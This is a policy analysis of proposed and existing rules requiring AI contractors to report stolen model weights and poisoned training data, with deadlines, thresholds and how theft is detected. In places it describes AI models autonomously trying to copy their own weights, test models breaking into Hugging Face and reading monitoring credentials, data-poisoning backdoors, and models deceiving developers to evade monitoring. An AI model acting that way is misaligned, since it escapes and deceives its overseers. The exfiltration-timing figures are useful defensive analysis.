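Other parts of the department, and civilian agencies, would get a copy only if the Secretary chose to send one, so an air force squadron that used the model every day would not automatically receive it. The bill sets no deadline for sharing reports within the department, but it gives the Secretary seven days to notify the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. If a company discovered a theft on September 1 and took the full 72 hours to report it, the notice to Congress would be due by September 11. For a weakness under clause E discovered the same day and reported at its deadline, the notice would be due by September 15.

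The rule on notifying Congress contains a drafting mistake. It refers to reports under subsection (b), which deals with guidance, but companies would submit their reports under subsection (c). The intention is clear enough, and an amendment could fix the mistake by changing one letter.

Section 5 contains no fines. A company that failed to report an incident would breach its contract, and the department could use its usual remedies, up to ending the contract. Ending the contract would hurt the department if it depended on the supplier. The bill requires the Secretary to protect trade secrets, classified information and details of unfixed weaknesses in the reports. It includes no instructions for how the department should respond to a reported incident.

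### The Senate committee's text and the October bill

The Senate committee's reporting duty is in section 1634 of *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A long passage in that section matches, word for word, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, the Banks–Gillibrand bill that Vincent (2026) quoted in October. Section 1634 is therefore a good guide to that bill's details, although the two differ on deadlines.

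The sponsors seem to want the bill for different reasons. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were working to steal American technology and "exploit any weak link". In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he raised concerns about Chinese nationals working at the companies. Gillibrand complained that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The reportable matters reflect both concerns, ranging from espionage to deceptive behaviour by the model.

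Section 1634 has two tests for who must report. The company must have, or be seeking, AI contracts with the department worth at least $100 million in total. It must also either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years or use a model from a company that did. A weapons maker that built a product on another company's frontier model could therefore be covered. The Secretary could require it to get the necessary information from the model's developer.

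Section 1634 doesn't specify whether the $100 million threshold applies to a contract's ceiling or to the orders placed under it, so the regulations would have to. A company whose contract has a $200 million ceiling but only $15 million in orders would be above the threshold by the first measure and far below it by the second.

S. 4656 would require a report only after something had gone wrong or the company had found a problem. Section 1634 would also require companies to describe their defences in advance: how they vet staff, guard against insiders, secure their supply chains and prevent theft, and when they give cloud providers or other outsiders access to the weights. A company would submit this description with its bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate. The department would then know something about a supplier's security before a theft, and could compare bidders.

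Section 1634 copies the list of incidents in clause D of S. 4656 almost exactly, from training data to update mechanisms, but requires a report only if the incident is "material".

Section 1634's 72-hour deadline is also narrower. It applies to anything that presents "an acute national security risk to the United States", but the text doesn't define "acute". The theft of a leading model's weights would presumably qualify, but a few hundred web pages planted to poison training data might not. A company would still have to report a material incident that wasn't acute, but the section sets no separate deadline for doing so. Unless the regulations set one, the company could wait until its next certification, up to 90 days later.

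The October bill would close part of that gap. According to Vincent, it would add a seven-day deadline for reporting material weaknesses or worrying conduct. The seven days would start when the company discovers that the issue is material, which could be some time after it discovers the issue itself.

The other half of section 1634 would have the Secretary publish voluntary advice on protecting weights and other sensitive assets from insiders and foreign spies. Jackson's amendment, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), contains a shorter version of the same idea. It has no dollar threshold and would cover any contractor that develops, maintains or operates AI systems for the department and has access to them. This broad coverage would burden companies little because the advice is optional. The amendment alone would not require contractors to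 report incidents to the department, even the theft of model weights.

### The House draft and its focus on harm

Section 1501 of the subcommittee's draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, defines an incident by what the AI system did, whereas both Senate texts define one mainly by what somebody did to a model. Under the House draft, an incident is an event in which the system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or materially degrades performance on a mission. Near misses also count if they could have caused significant harm. The draft separately covers vulnerabilities, meaning exploitable weaknesses that could have such effects.

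The failure of the army's drone software to spot 15 of 20 tanks would be reportable under section 1501, whether the cause was an adversarial patch designed using stolen weights, a backdoor or careless labelling. Someone in the field could report the failure without knowing its cause, which is an advantage because finding the cause may take months.

The theft that made the patch possible wouldn't itself be an incident, because copying weights doesn't change how the system behaves. The flaw that let the thief in might be a vulnerability, but only if it could affect the system's performance, integrity, safety or behaviour. A flaw that only let someone read the files fits that definition poorly. The programme also covers problems in AI systems "within the Department of Defense", and a company's own data centre is arguably outside that. The draft would therefore be better at catching the damage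 from a theft than at giving warning of it.

Data poisoning fits the proposals better than weight theft does. A backdoor planted through poisoning is an exploitable weakness, so it would be reportable as soon as somebody found it, even if nobody had ever used the trigger.

Section 1501 requires "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline in hours. It also doesn't specify who must report. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes this and calls the definitions "incredibly broad". The draft would let service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors report in good faith. The department couldn't punish them "on the basis of that report alone", which Wiley considered less protection than contractors might hope for. A contracting officer could presumably still act on what an investigation later uncovered.

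The House draft is much more specific than the Senate texts about how to respond to a report. An official would sort each report by whether it needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. A department-wide problem would require a written plan, and someone would have to confirm that any fixes in it were in place before the system could stay in operational use. The programme would also need a way to get logs and model information promptly, because investigators would need both to find a backdoor's source.

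| | S. 4656 | Section 1634 | House section 1501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Suppliers of designated frontier models | Companies with $100 million in AI contracts and a link to $1 billion in AI research spending | Unclear |
| Theft of weights | Covered, with attempts | Covered if material, and attempts at access | Probably not covered |
| Data poisoning | Covered, with no threshold | Covered if material | Covered once it causes harm or someone finds the weakness |
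| Deadline | 72 hours or 7 days | 72 hours if acute; the October bill adds a 7-day tier | "Prompt" |
| Regular certification | No | Every 90 days | No |
| Protection from retaliation | No | No | Yes, for good-faith reports |
| Required response | None | None | Corrective plan for department-wide problems |

### One bad page in a web crawl

Clause D of S. 4656 covers the poisoning of training data and sets no threshold, so as written it applies to even a single malicious page. For example, the crawler trap Nepenthes got a page of nonsense into the public dataset FineWeb. If making that page counts as poisoning, a covered contractor that trained on it would have to report it within 72 hours of learning that it was in the data, even though one page almost certainly had no effect on the model.

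The number of reports could become unreasonably large. If one page in a million were malicious, a crawl of three billion pages would contain 3,000 of them. The word "corruption" could add more reports, because it could include data scrambled by a faulty disk. It is also unclear whether "unauthorized" applies to the whole list or only to "alteration". If it applies only to "alteration", a developer who deliberately rewrites its own training data is arguably manipulating it, although it would be unreasonable to require a report.

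One argument for a narrower reading is that the Secretary's guidance must include factors for deciding "whether an incident is material or reportable", which suggests that some listed incidents aren't. The guidance could exclude isolated pages.

The literal reading still seems stronger because of the wording elsewhere in the U.S. Senate text, even though that reading would produce a rule hardly anyone could want. Clauses C, E and F each contain a threshold and clause D doesn't, and courts often treat such a difference as deliberate. The seven-day deadline also refers to the guidance and to what a reasonable person would consider material, while the 72-hour deadline refers to neither.

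Adding the word "material", as section 1634 does, would remove the trivial cases. But a company can't tell within three days whether 250 planted documents have changed a frontier model, so one that wanted to avoid reporting could truthfully say it had no evidence of a material effect.

A better threshold would depend on things a company can check quickly, such as whether it has reasonable grounds to suspect intent and whether the model has trained on the data. The Nepenthes page might still meet that threshold because FineWeb is a training set, so the guidance would also need a minimum number of documents. Nobody knows the right number, but it would have to be well below the 250 that were enough in the gibberish experiment.

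### Two deadlines for the same weakness

Suppose an engineer discovers that a wrong setting has let every employee read a folder of checkpoints, though there is no sign that anyone copied them. Clauses A and E both seem to cover this. Clause A would give contractors 72 hours to report credible evidence of "material vulnerabilities" relating to the theft of weights. Clause E would give them seven days to report a material vulnerability that could permit a model's "extraction".

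One way to reconcile the two is to limit clause A to weaknesses connected with an actual theft or attempt, and leave clause E for weaknesses that nobody has used. Each clause would then have a separate purpose, and the phrase "any such theft" in clause A slightly supports this reading. But a company often can't tell whether anyone has used a weakness, especially when a wrong setting has been in place for months and the logs go back only a few weeks.

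A careful company would report within 72 hours, but the ambiguity would let a company that wanted four extra days defend the longer deadline in good faith. Congress could fix this by stating that the shorter deadline applies whenever an incident fits more than one clause, or by setting the same deadline for all weaknesses that expose weights.

### Models the department never bought

The reporting clause in S. 4656 applies to any model that the contractor "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided". Only clause C requires a connection to a model provided to the Pentagon. So a covered contractor would have to tell the Pentagon if someone stole the weights of its shopping assistant.

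Covering models the department doesn't use is partly sensible. A company's most valuable weights may belong to an unreleased model that the department will perhaps be using in six months, and the department would want to know if they were stolen. It would also want to know about an intruder who reached a shopping assistant, because companies tend to keep several models on the same systems and the intruder may have been close to the military's model.

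The word "hosted" makes the reporting requirement much broader. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which both have agreements covering the department's classified networks, run other organisations' models on their clouds. If either became a covered contractor, it would have to report the theft of a hospital's private model from its cloud, even though the hospital has no contract with the Pentagon and may not want it to know. Clause A isn't limited to frontier models, so the stolen model could be a small one that sorts X-rays.

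A narrower rule could cover the contractor's own models, including unreleased ones, and anything that shares systems with a model the department uses. It would leave out very little that the military needs. Section 1634 is also broad, covering any model that the company has "developed or used", but its materiality threshold would probably exclude the hospital's model.

The duty may be too narrow when a model reaches the department through a reseller. If a cloud company sells the department access to a model that another firm developed, the cloud company "provides" the model, but it isn't clear that the developer does anything "under a covered contract" if it never signed one. The duty would then leave out the firm most likely to discover a theft. Section 1634 expressly addresses this case by letting the Secretary require the contractor to get information from the developer, though the contractor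 would still depend on the developer's cooperation.

### A small firm's targeting model

The detector in the tank example doesn't fit S. 4656's definition of a frontier model well. The definition covers a general-purpose model, a foundation model or another "large-scale model" that the Secretary designates because of its scale, capability, operational use or potential for misuse. Software that only labels vehicles in drone video isn't general-purpose, and it may be small enough to run on the drone.

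Picking out tanks is clearly an "operational use", but that is a reason to designate a model only if the model already belongs to one of the three types. To include the detector, a Secretary would have to argue that it was large-scale or that the public detector it was built on was a foundation model. The bill also doesn't specify whether a fine-tuned copy of a designated model is also designated, which would matter to the many small firms that build on open models.

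A company that made the detector and also supplied a frontier model would have to report the theft of the detector's weights, but a 30-person firm that made only the detector would not, although the enemy would gain just as much. Section 1634 would also leave out the small firm unless its AI contracts reached $100 million. House section 1501 would cover the small firm's detector but might not cover its theft.

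Of the gaps in these texts, this one matters most for the harms that researchers have demonstrated. In most published experiments on fooling military-style AI, researchers attack small image detectors, not chatbots. A simple remedy would be to extend the duty to any model that the department uses in what S. 4656 calls a high-consequence application, which the bill already defines to include support for lethal targeting. The paperwork for small firms would be modest if the duty covered only confirmed thefts and tampering.

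### Break-ins by a model and by foreign rivals

Clause A of S. 4656 covers incidents in which a model autonomously tries to copy out weights, including its own, or to get unauthorised access to systems that contain them. The company doesn't have to work out whether a person was behind the incident before reporting it.

Clause A could also cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The models took no weights, but the wording arguably fits if the systems they broke into held weights. If it doesn't fit, clause F would require a report of "unauthorized autonomous action" within seven days. OpenAI would have had to report the event either way, assuming the Secretary had designated one of its models.

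The same wording could discourage safety tests. Companies deliberately put models in situations where they might try to copy themselves, and clause A has no exception for tests. The Apollo Research experiments used fake files, but a more realistic test on a sealed network might use real weights, and the company would then have to report each attempt within 72 hours. The guidance should exempt tests that stay inside the test environment.

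Distillation falls outside the part of clause A on theft, but it may come under clause B, which covers a foreign adversary's attempts to acquire intellectual property related to a model by "deceptive means". Using thousands of fraudulent accounts is certainly deceptive. The bill doesn't define "foreign adversary", though, so it's unclear whether a private Chinese company counts as one. The clause also covers an "individual" acting for an adversary, but the bill defines an individual as a natural person, so a company acting for a foreign government might not be covered.

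Clause B is also hard to apply because a company can usually detect an attempted break-in long before it knows who was responsible. If the reporting deadline runs from when the company identifies a foreign adversary, a company that never investigates will never have to report under this clause. Running the deadline from the attempt would force companies to guess whether a foreign adversary was involved. Section 1634 drops the foreign-adversary requirement and covers "any attempt" to get unauthorised access to sensitive information about a model. Read literally, that includes every fraudulent email to an engineer, though most would matter too little to trigger the 72-hour deadline.

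### What became of the proposals

The House Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee reported its own bill 11 days later. The final text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On December 8 its bill number was still blank, and both chambers had yet to pass it and send it to the president.

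The committees' work in June doesn't show whether a reporting duty made it into the final text, because Congress can drop provisions later. For example, Title II of the final text, on research, includes the Senate committee's framework for assessing quantum computing programmes but not the House subcommittee's policy on buying quantum computers, which was in the same title of the House draft. Title II also includes a pilot programme on software for securing the data in AI systems, but this is not a reporting duty.

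Among the AI proposals, Jackson's amendment was for title VIII, House section 1501 was in title XV on cyberspace, and section 1634 was in title XVI of the Senate bill. Negotiators can move, rewrite or drop any of these, so a contractor should go by the wording of the signed act, not any version from June.

S. 4656 and the October bill don't depend on the defence act, but both will lapse if they haven't passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends. Gillibrand and Banks would then have to reintroduce theirs, which would at least give them a chance to add a threshold to clause D.

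## How other laws and bills treat the same events

Defence contractors already work under a 72-hour reporting rule, whether or not Congress passes any of the 2026 proposals. But that rule protects the defence department's information, which a supplier's model may not contain. California, New York and the European Union have rules for AI developers that mention model weights directly, but under the two state laws the theft of weights is reportable only if it leads to harm.

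### The 72-hour clause in defence contracts

The rule is a standard clause in the department's contracting regulations, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) requires contractors to report a cyber incident through a Pentagon website within 72 hours of discovering it. The department reorganised its cybersecurity clauses in 2026 but kept this one, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

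Whether the clause covers stolen weights depends mostly on which computer held them. It applies to unclassified systems that hold "covered defense information", meaning sensitive unclassified material that the department supplied or that the contractor developed or used for the contract. The contractor must report an intrusion that harms such a system, whatever the intruder took. If someone stole the weights of a company's best model from a training cluster that held no such information, the clause would normally require no report.

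The weights might themselves be covered defence information. The clause protects technical information that has a military or space application and is subject to controls on its release. Its examples include source code, executable code and data sets, but not weights. A vehicle detector fine-tuned on the army's photographs could well qualify, but a chatbot that anyone can subscribe to probably wouldn't.

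The clause therefore works best in a case that S. 4656 would not cover. The clause sets no minimum size for the company or the model, so a 30-person firm that makes only a vehicle detector must report an intrusion into the system where it keeps the army's photographs. Subcontractors that handle such information must also report directly to the department and give the main contractor the report number.

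How the thief took the weights also matters, because the clause defines a cyber incident as "actions taken through the use of computer networks". An employee who copies a checkpoint over the company's network to a private drive has caused a cyber incident. If the employee unplugs a disk and carries it out, the company could argue that no network was involved.

The clause clearly covers data poisoning when an intruder breaks into a covered system and changes the labels on army photographs, because it counts unauthorised modification as a compromise. Its application is less clear when the data is poisoned in public. If an enemy adds mislabelled images of tanks to a public collection and a contractor downloads the collection onto a covered system, the clause arguably applies, because the enemy acted through a network and the effect on the system is at least "potentially adverse". But a contractor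 would probably read the clause as being about break-ins and not think to report the download.

The clause has stronger requirements for what happens after a report. The contractor must keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give the department access to whatever it needs for a forensic analysis. Both would help an investigator find out whether someone had altered a checkpoint. Under *Subpart 204.73*, the part of the regulations that governs the clause, officials can't treat a report by itself as evidence of inadequate security.

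### Commercial products, cloud services and prototypes

Most military AI suppliers sell the department something close to what they sell everyone else. The clause also applies to commercial products and services, except in contracts solely for off-the-shelf items, which are goods sold widely to the public and supplied to the government unchanged. A standard software package could fall under the exception, but a model that the supplier hosts and updates is more like a service, and a model adapted for the military has been changed.

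When the department buys a model as a cloud service, a companion clause requires the contractor to report cyber incidents related to that service. This should cover an intruder copying weights from the servers that serve military users. If the intruder copies the same weights from the training cluster, the company could argue that the incident didn't involve the service, even though the thief now has the model the military uses.

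Some of the largest deals may fall outside both clauses. OpenAI's $200 million award in 2025 was an "other transaction" agreement, which lets the department buy prototypes outside its normal contracting regulations. The reporting clause applies to a company under such an agreement only if the two sides include it. The clause also doesn't cover classified systems, and contractors that hold classified information have separate duties under the National Industrial Security Program.

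Britain's Ministry of Defence uses a comparable contract condition, DEFCON 658, which requires contractors to report cyber incidents immediately. It protects information that could reveal the ministry's capabilities, activities or personnel. The weights of a general-purpose model usually reveal none of these, so the condition has much the same gap as the American clause.

### What Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act

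U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework specifically for AI that covers data poisoning, tampering and the "theft of artificial intelligence systems or data". It expressly includes model weights, the data used to develop a model and the software used to evaluate it. The framework must also cover incident reporting procedures, so it could create a duty to report weight theft and data poisoning without a new act of Congress.

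Section 1513 directs the Secretary of Defense to act and does not yet require companies to report anything. The department must first write the framework and then put it into the contracting regulations or take similar action. In doing so, it must weigh the security benefits against the slowing of AI development. Unlike S. 4656, the section covers only systems that the department has acquired, so the theft of an unreleased model could fall outside it.

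U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers the Defense Department's security policy for AI. Its list of threats includes model tampering, data leakage, model extraction and supply chain attacks, and it calls for standards against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". It doesn't use the words "data poisoning" or "theft", but poisoning fits under several of these terms. Copying the weight files is harder to place, because "model extraction" often means reconstructing a model from its answers. The list only gives examples, though, so it may still cover such copying.

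The act became law on December 18, 2025, and the policy was due within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The department also had to review its AI security and report the results, including any gaps and any new powers it needed, to the two Armed Services Committees by August 31. About three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still to come.

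According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress update to Congress, also June 16, but none for the framework itself. The department doesn't appear to have published the framework. In July it revised its contracting rules on information security. The covering memo, Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), lists the executive orders, memos and court order that the revision carries out, and Section 1513 isn't among them. The department may have made more progress than this suggests, since it can send updates to Congress without publishing them.

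### The suspended certification programme

Under Section 1513, the department must build on its existing security programmes as far as feasible. The section names the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors that handle sensitive information have the security their contracts require. The programme's main standard is NIST's Special Publication 800-171, whose 110 requirements include keeping logs and preparing to respond to incidents.

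Contractors have mostly assessed themselves so far. Phase II of CMMC, due to start on November 10, 2026, would have required outside assessors for many of them. The Department of War suspended it on July 13 and began a review, but kept the self-assessments. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that the department would also carry out some assessments itself.

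The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for contractors' views, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said over half supported the pause. Some respondents asked why the programme had ever started, and Davies said it had been too hard on small and medium-sized firms. Outside assessors, who lost business from the decision, asked how the department would now prove that contractors were following the rules, which Davies conceded was unresolved. By late October the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

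The suspension does not change the 72-hour clause, and the July memo still requires contractors to meet the clause's baseline security standard. But a company can report only the incidents it notices, and it may miss them if its logs are worse than it thinks. An outside assessor might have found the problem with the logs.

Phase II would have done little to protect most model weights anyway, because the assessments concern systems that hold the department's information. Davies similarly criticised the programme for focusing on data and ignoring the equipment on manufacturing lines. It would also overlook a training cluster with no military data on it. Delay may be the bigger problem. Crowell & Moring noted that CMMC itself began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act and took years to come into effect, and section 1513's framework is supposed to extend a programme that the department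 is now redesigning.

### California's law

*California SB 53* (2025) counts unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. That is nearly as broad as the theft clause in S. 4656, but it applies only if the event "results in death or bodily injury". A developer may therefore never have to tell California about a spy who copies a model's weights and uses them quietly for years.

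The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A theft counts as a critical safety incident only once it has injured someone, so the 24-hour deadline applies to a theft only when someone has already been injured and more injuries may follow.

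SB 53 doesn't mention data poisoning. A prosecutor could perhaps argue that poisoned data causes an unauthorised "modification" of the weights. The developer would reply that its own training program changed the weights as intended, and that only the data was bad. Even if the prosecutor won that argument, the incident would be reportable only if someone was hurt.

Poisoning could be reportable without an injury in one unusual case, because the law also covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A backdoor that made a model hide its actions from the company's monitors might qualify, but one that only made it label a tank as a truck wouldn't. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government," so the law fits military harms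 even less well.

The law's definition of a frontier model is a general-purpose one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A common estimate is

calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 calculations, just over the threshold. The largest model in the gibberish experiment, which had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, took about 2 × 10^22, or roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold. A small vehicle detector also falls far below it.

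SB 53 also mostly excludes fine-tuned versions of other companies' models, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, that much computing power. For example, a contractor that fine-tuned an open model on sensitive army documents would have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft of the resulting model, even if someone got hurt.

California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may pass reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security, but they don't have to. A report to California might therefore eventually reach the Pentagon. The law also allows the office to accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict and aims to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chose this option could follow the federal rule alone,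 but breaking it would also violate California law. The DFARS clause would be a poor fit because its purpose is to protect military information.

### New York's law before and after its amendment

New York's RAISE Act shows how a legislature can narrow a duty to report stolen weights. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of model weights", according to the National Law Review. Nobody had to be hurt, but the event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a leading model's weights would have had a good chance of meeting that test.

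Hochul had already agreed with lawmakers to amend the law. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the amended version as covering unauthorised access to weights that causes harm. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

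New York's deadline is still much shorter than California's. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred, wording that Hochul announced when signing the original bill, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

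The two states otherwise cover nearly the same companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both use the same computing threshold. New York exempts academic institutions and limits its law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The geographic limit makes little difference for a company with a public website.

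### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules.

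The code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in its own right and gives "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example, which includes a model copying its own weights. The developer sends a first report to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, within five days of becoming aware of the breach, and updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

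This wording doesn't require an injury, so the code contains the clearest existing duty to report stolen weights. The act defines a serious incident more narrowly, by consequences such as death or damage to critical infrastructure. A company that hasn't signed the code could therefore argue that a theft with no known victims isn't a serious incident.

The code is weaker on poisoning. Its security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering, but it doesn't list tampering as something to report. A break-in at a developer's data store might count as a serious breach whatever the intruder did there. But false text on a public website breaches nobody's security, so a developer that found it in its training data probably wouldn't have to report it unless serious harm followed.

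### Weights are named more often than poisoning

| Rule | Stolen weights | Poisoned training data | Must harm come first? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS clause | Covered if the theft affects defence information or a system that holds it | Same, but unclear for data planted in public | No | 72 hours |
| Section 1513 | Named | Named | No duty on companies yet | None yet |
| SB 53 | Named | Not named | Yes, for theft | 15 days |
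| RAISE, as amended | Named | Not named | Yes, for theft | 72 hours from determination |
| EU code | Named | Not named as reportable | No, for a serious breach | 5 days |

All three civilian rules mention weights, but none lists poisoning as a reportable incident. The original RAISE Act likewise listed six ways to lose control of weights but none to corrupt training data. The most likely reason is that these laws focus on catastrophes such as biological attacks, and it's easy to see how a stolen model could contribute to one. Poisoning looks more like a product defect. A military buyer has more reason to care about it, because an enemy could trigger a hidden defect and use it as a weapon.

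The California and New York laws name model weights, but they require a report of a theft only after it has caused the kind of damage that an early warning might have prevented. The DFARS clause never mentions weights, yet it could lead to an earlier report than either law if the thief broke into a computer system that the clause covers.

Two federal proposals would add general reporting duties for AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would require reports to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days.

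### One theft, several reports

Suppose a company sells the same general-purpose model to the Pentagon and to customers in California, New York and the EU, where it has signed the code. At noon on February 1, 2027, the company discovers that an intruder has copied the weights from its training cluster. The cluster holds no defence information, and nobody has been hurt.

| Rule | Is a report due? | Deadline | Recipient |
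|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes | February 6 | European AI Office |
| DFARS clause | Probably not | None | The Pentagon's reporting website, if the clause applied |
| SB 53 | Not unless the theft causes injury | 15 days after discovering that it has | California Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE | Not unless the theft causes harm | 72 hours after determining that it has | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services |

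The European Commission would therefore learn of the theft within a week, while the American military, which uses the model, might not be told. The company could tell the Pentagon voluntarily, or its contract might require it to. S. 4656 would require a report by noon on February 4 if the model were designated. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would probably set the same deadline.

The answer would change if the company learned at noon on February 20 that the intruder had also reached a separate system, where the company fine-tunes a version of the model on sensitive but unclassified army documents. If its contract includes the DFARS clause, the company would have to report by noon on February 23 and preserve copies of the affected systems until at least May 24. The Pentagon would find out three weeks after the company first discovered the theft, and only because the intruder had also reached the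 second system.

The state reports might come months later. At noon on June 1, the company learns that criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. If it determines at once that this is a critical safety incident, New York's report is due by noon on June 4 and California's by June 16. If the attack is still putting patients in imminent danger, California's 24-hour rule also applies. The company might dispute that the theft caused the injury, especially if the criminals could have done the same with an open model.

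Suppose instead that on February 1 the company finds 300 planted web pages in the model's training data, all with the same hidden instruction. Nobody has broken in or been hurt, and the data never reached a system that holds defence information. None of the four rules would clearly require a report, but Clause D of S. 4656 would require one within 72 hours.

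## How theft and poisoning are discovered, and when the reporting clock starts

The company would have 72 hours from finding those 300 planted pages to report them. If it never found them, it would break no rule by not reporting them. A reporting duty therefore depends on how well suppliers can detect theft and poisoning, and on what the law counts as discovery.

### Suspicion, confirmation and attribution

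Companies usually learn about an incident in stages. Suppose an alarm on March 2 shows that an engineer's account has read a whole checkpoint, so the company suspects a theft. On March 11 investigators confirm it when they find that the file went to a server abroad. In November they attribute it to a foreign intelligence service that had the engineer's password. Under a rule that requires a report within 72 hours of discovery, the report is due on March 5 if discovery means suspicion, on March 14 if it means confirmation, and in November if it means attribution.

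Existing rules start the reporting clock at different points. The DFARS clause in defence contracts sets a threshold close to suspicion, because its definition of a compromise includes cases where copying "may have occurred". The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a US law from 2022, counts 72 hours from when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. European data protection regulators start the clock when a company has a reasonable degree of certainty. New York's RAISE Act comes closest to requiring confirmation, since its clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

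American health-privacy rules treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence, so a breach can count as discovered even if the organisation didn't look hard enough to find it. Any employee's knowledge counts as the organisation's, unless that employee committed the breach.

Reasonable belief, combined with a duty of diligence, is probably the best test for when an AI supplier's reporting clock starts, because a rule that required certainty would miss real thefts. Attribution is a worse test because customers can act without knowing who or what was behind an attack. When Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16, 2026, it knew how the intruder had got in but not which AI model was behind the attack. It could still advise users to replace their access tokens.

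Clause A of S. 4656 comes close to this test for weights, since credible evidence of an attempted theft is enough. Clause D has no similar wording for poisoning, so a company could argue that it hasn't discovered poisoning until it is sure the poisoning happened.

### Catching a copy on its way out

A thief has to read the weight files and then move them, and a company can watch for both steps. Storage software can log which account read which file, and how much of it. A large read is weak evidence of theft by itself, because the programs that train and host models routinely load whole checkpoints. An alarm is more useful if it is triggered by an unusual combination, such as a person's account reading a file that only programs normally read, followed by a large transfer to an unfamiliar machine.

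Logs help only if the company keeps them long enough and the intruder can't interfere with them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Even intact logs can't rule out a theft. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the logs reviewed doesn't mean no data got out.

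A company can also limit how fast data leaves. The time a copy takes is

copying time = size in bits ÷ connection speed

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, or about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

| What the thief copies | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits | 10 megabits |
|---|---|---|---|
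| One trillion weights at two bytes each | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 18.5 days |
| The same model at one byte each | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| The same model at half a byte each | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| Half a gigabyte of fine-tuning changes | 4 seconds | 40 seconds | 7 minutes |

Low limits on outgoing data are practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A user who receives 100 tokens a second gets roughly 400 bytes a second, so a 10-megabit connection could carry answers to about 3,000 people at once. But a limit only gives someone more time to notice the transfer, and it adds almost no time for a small file, such as the secret part of a fine-tuned model.

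AI companies have said a little in public about these limits. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that its research systems could send traffic only to approved internet addresses. In May 2025 Anthropic said it was restricting the rate of outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and that fewer people and programs have standing access to systems containing weights. None of these statements gives a transfer speed, so a customer can't work out how long a theft would take.

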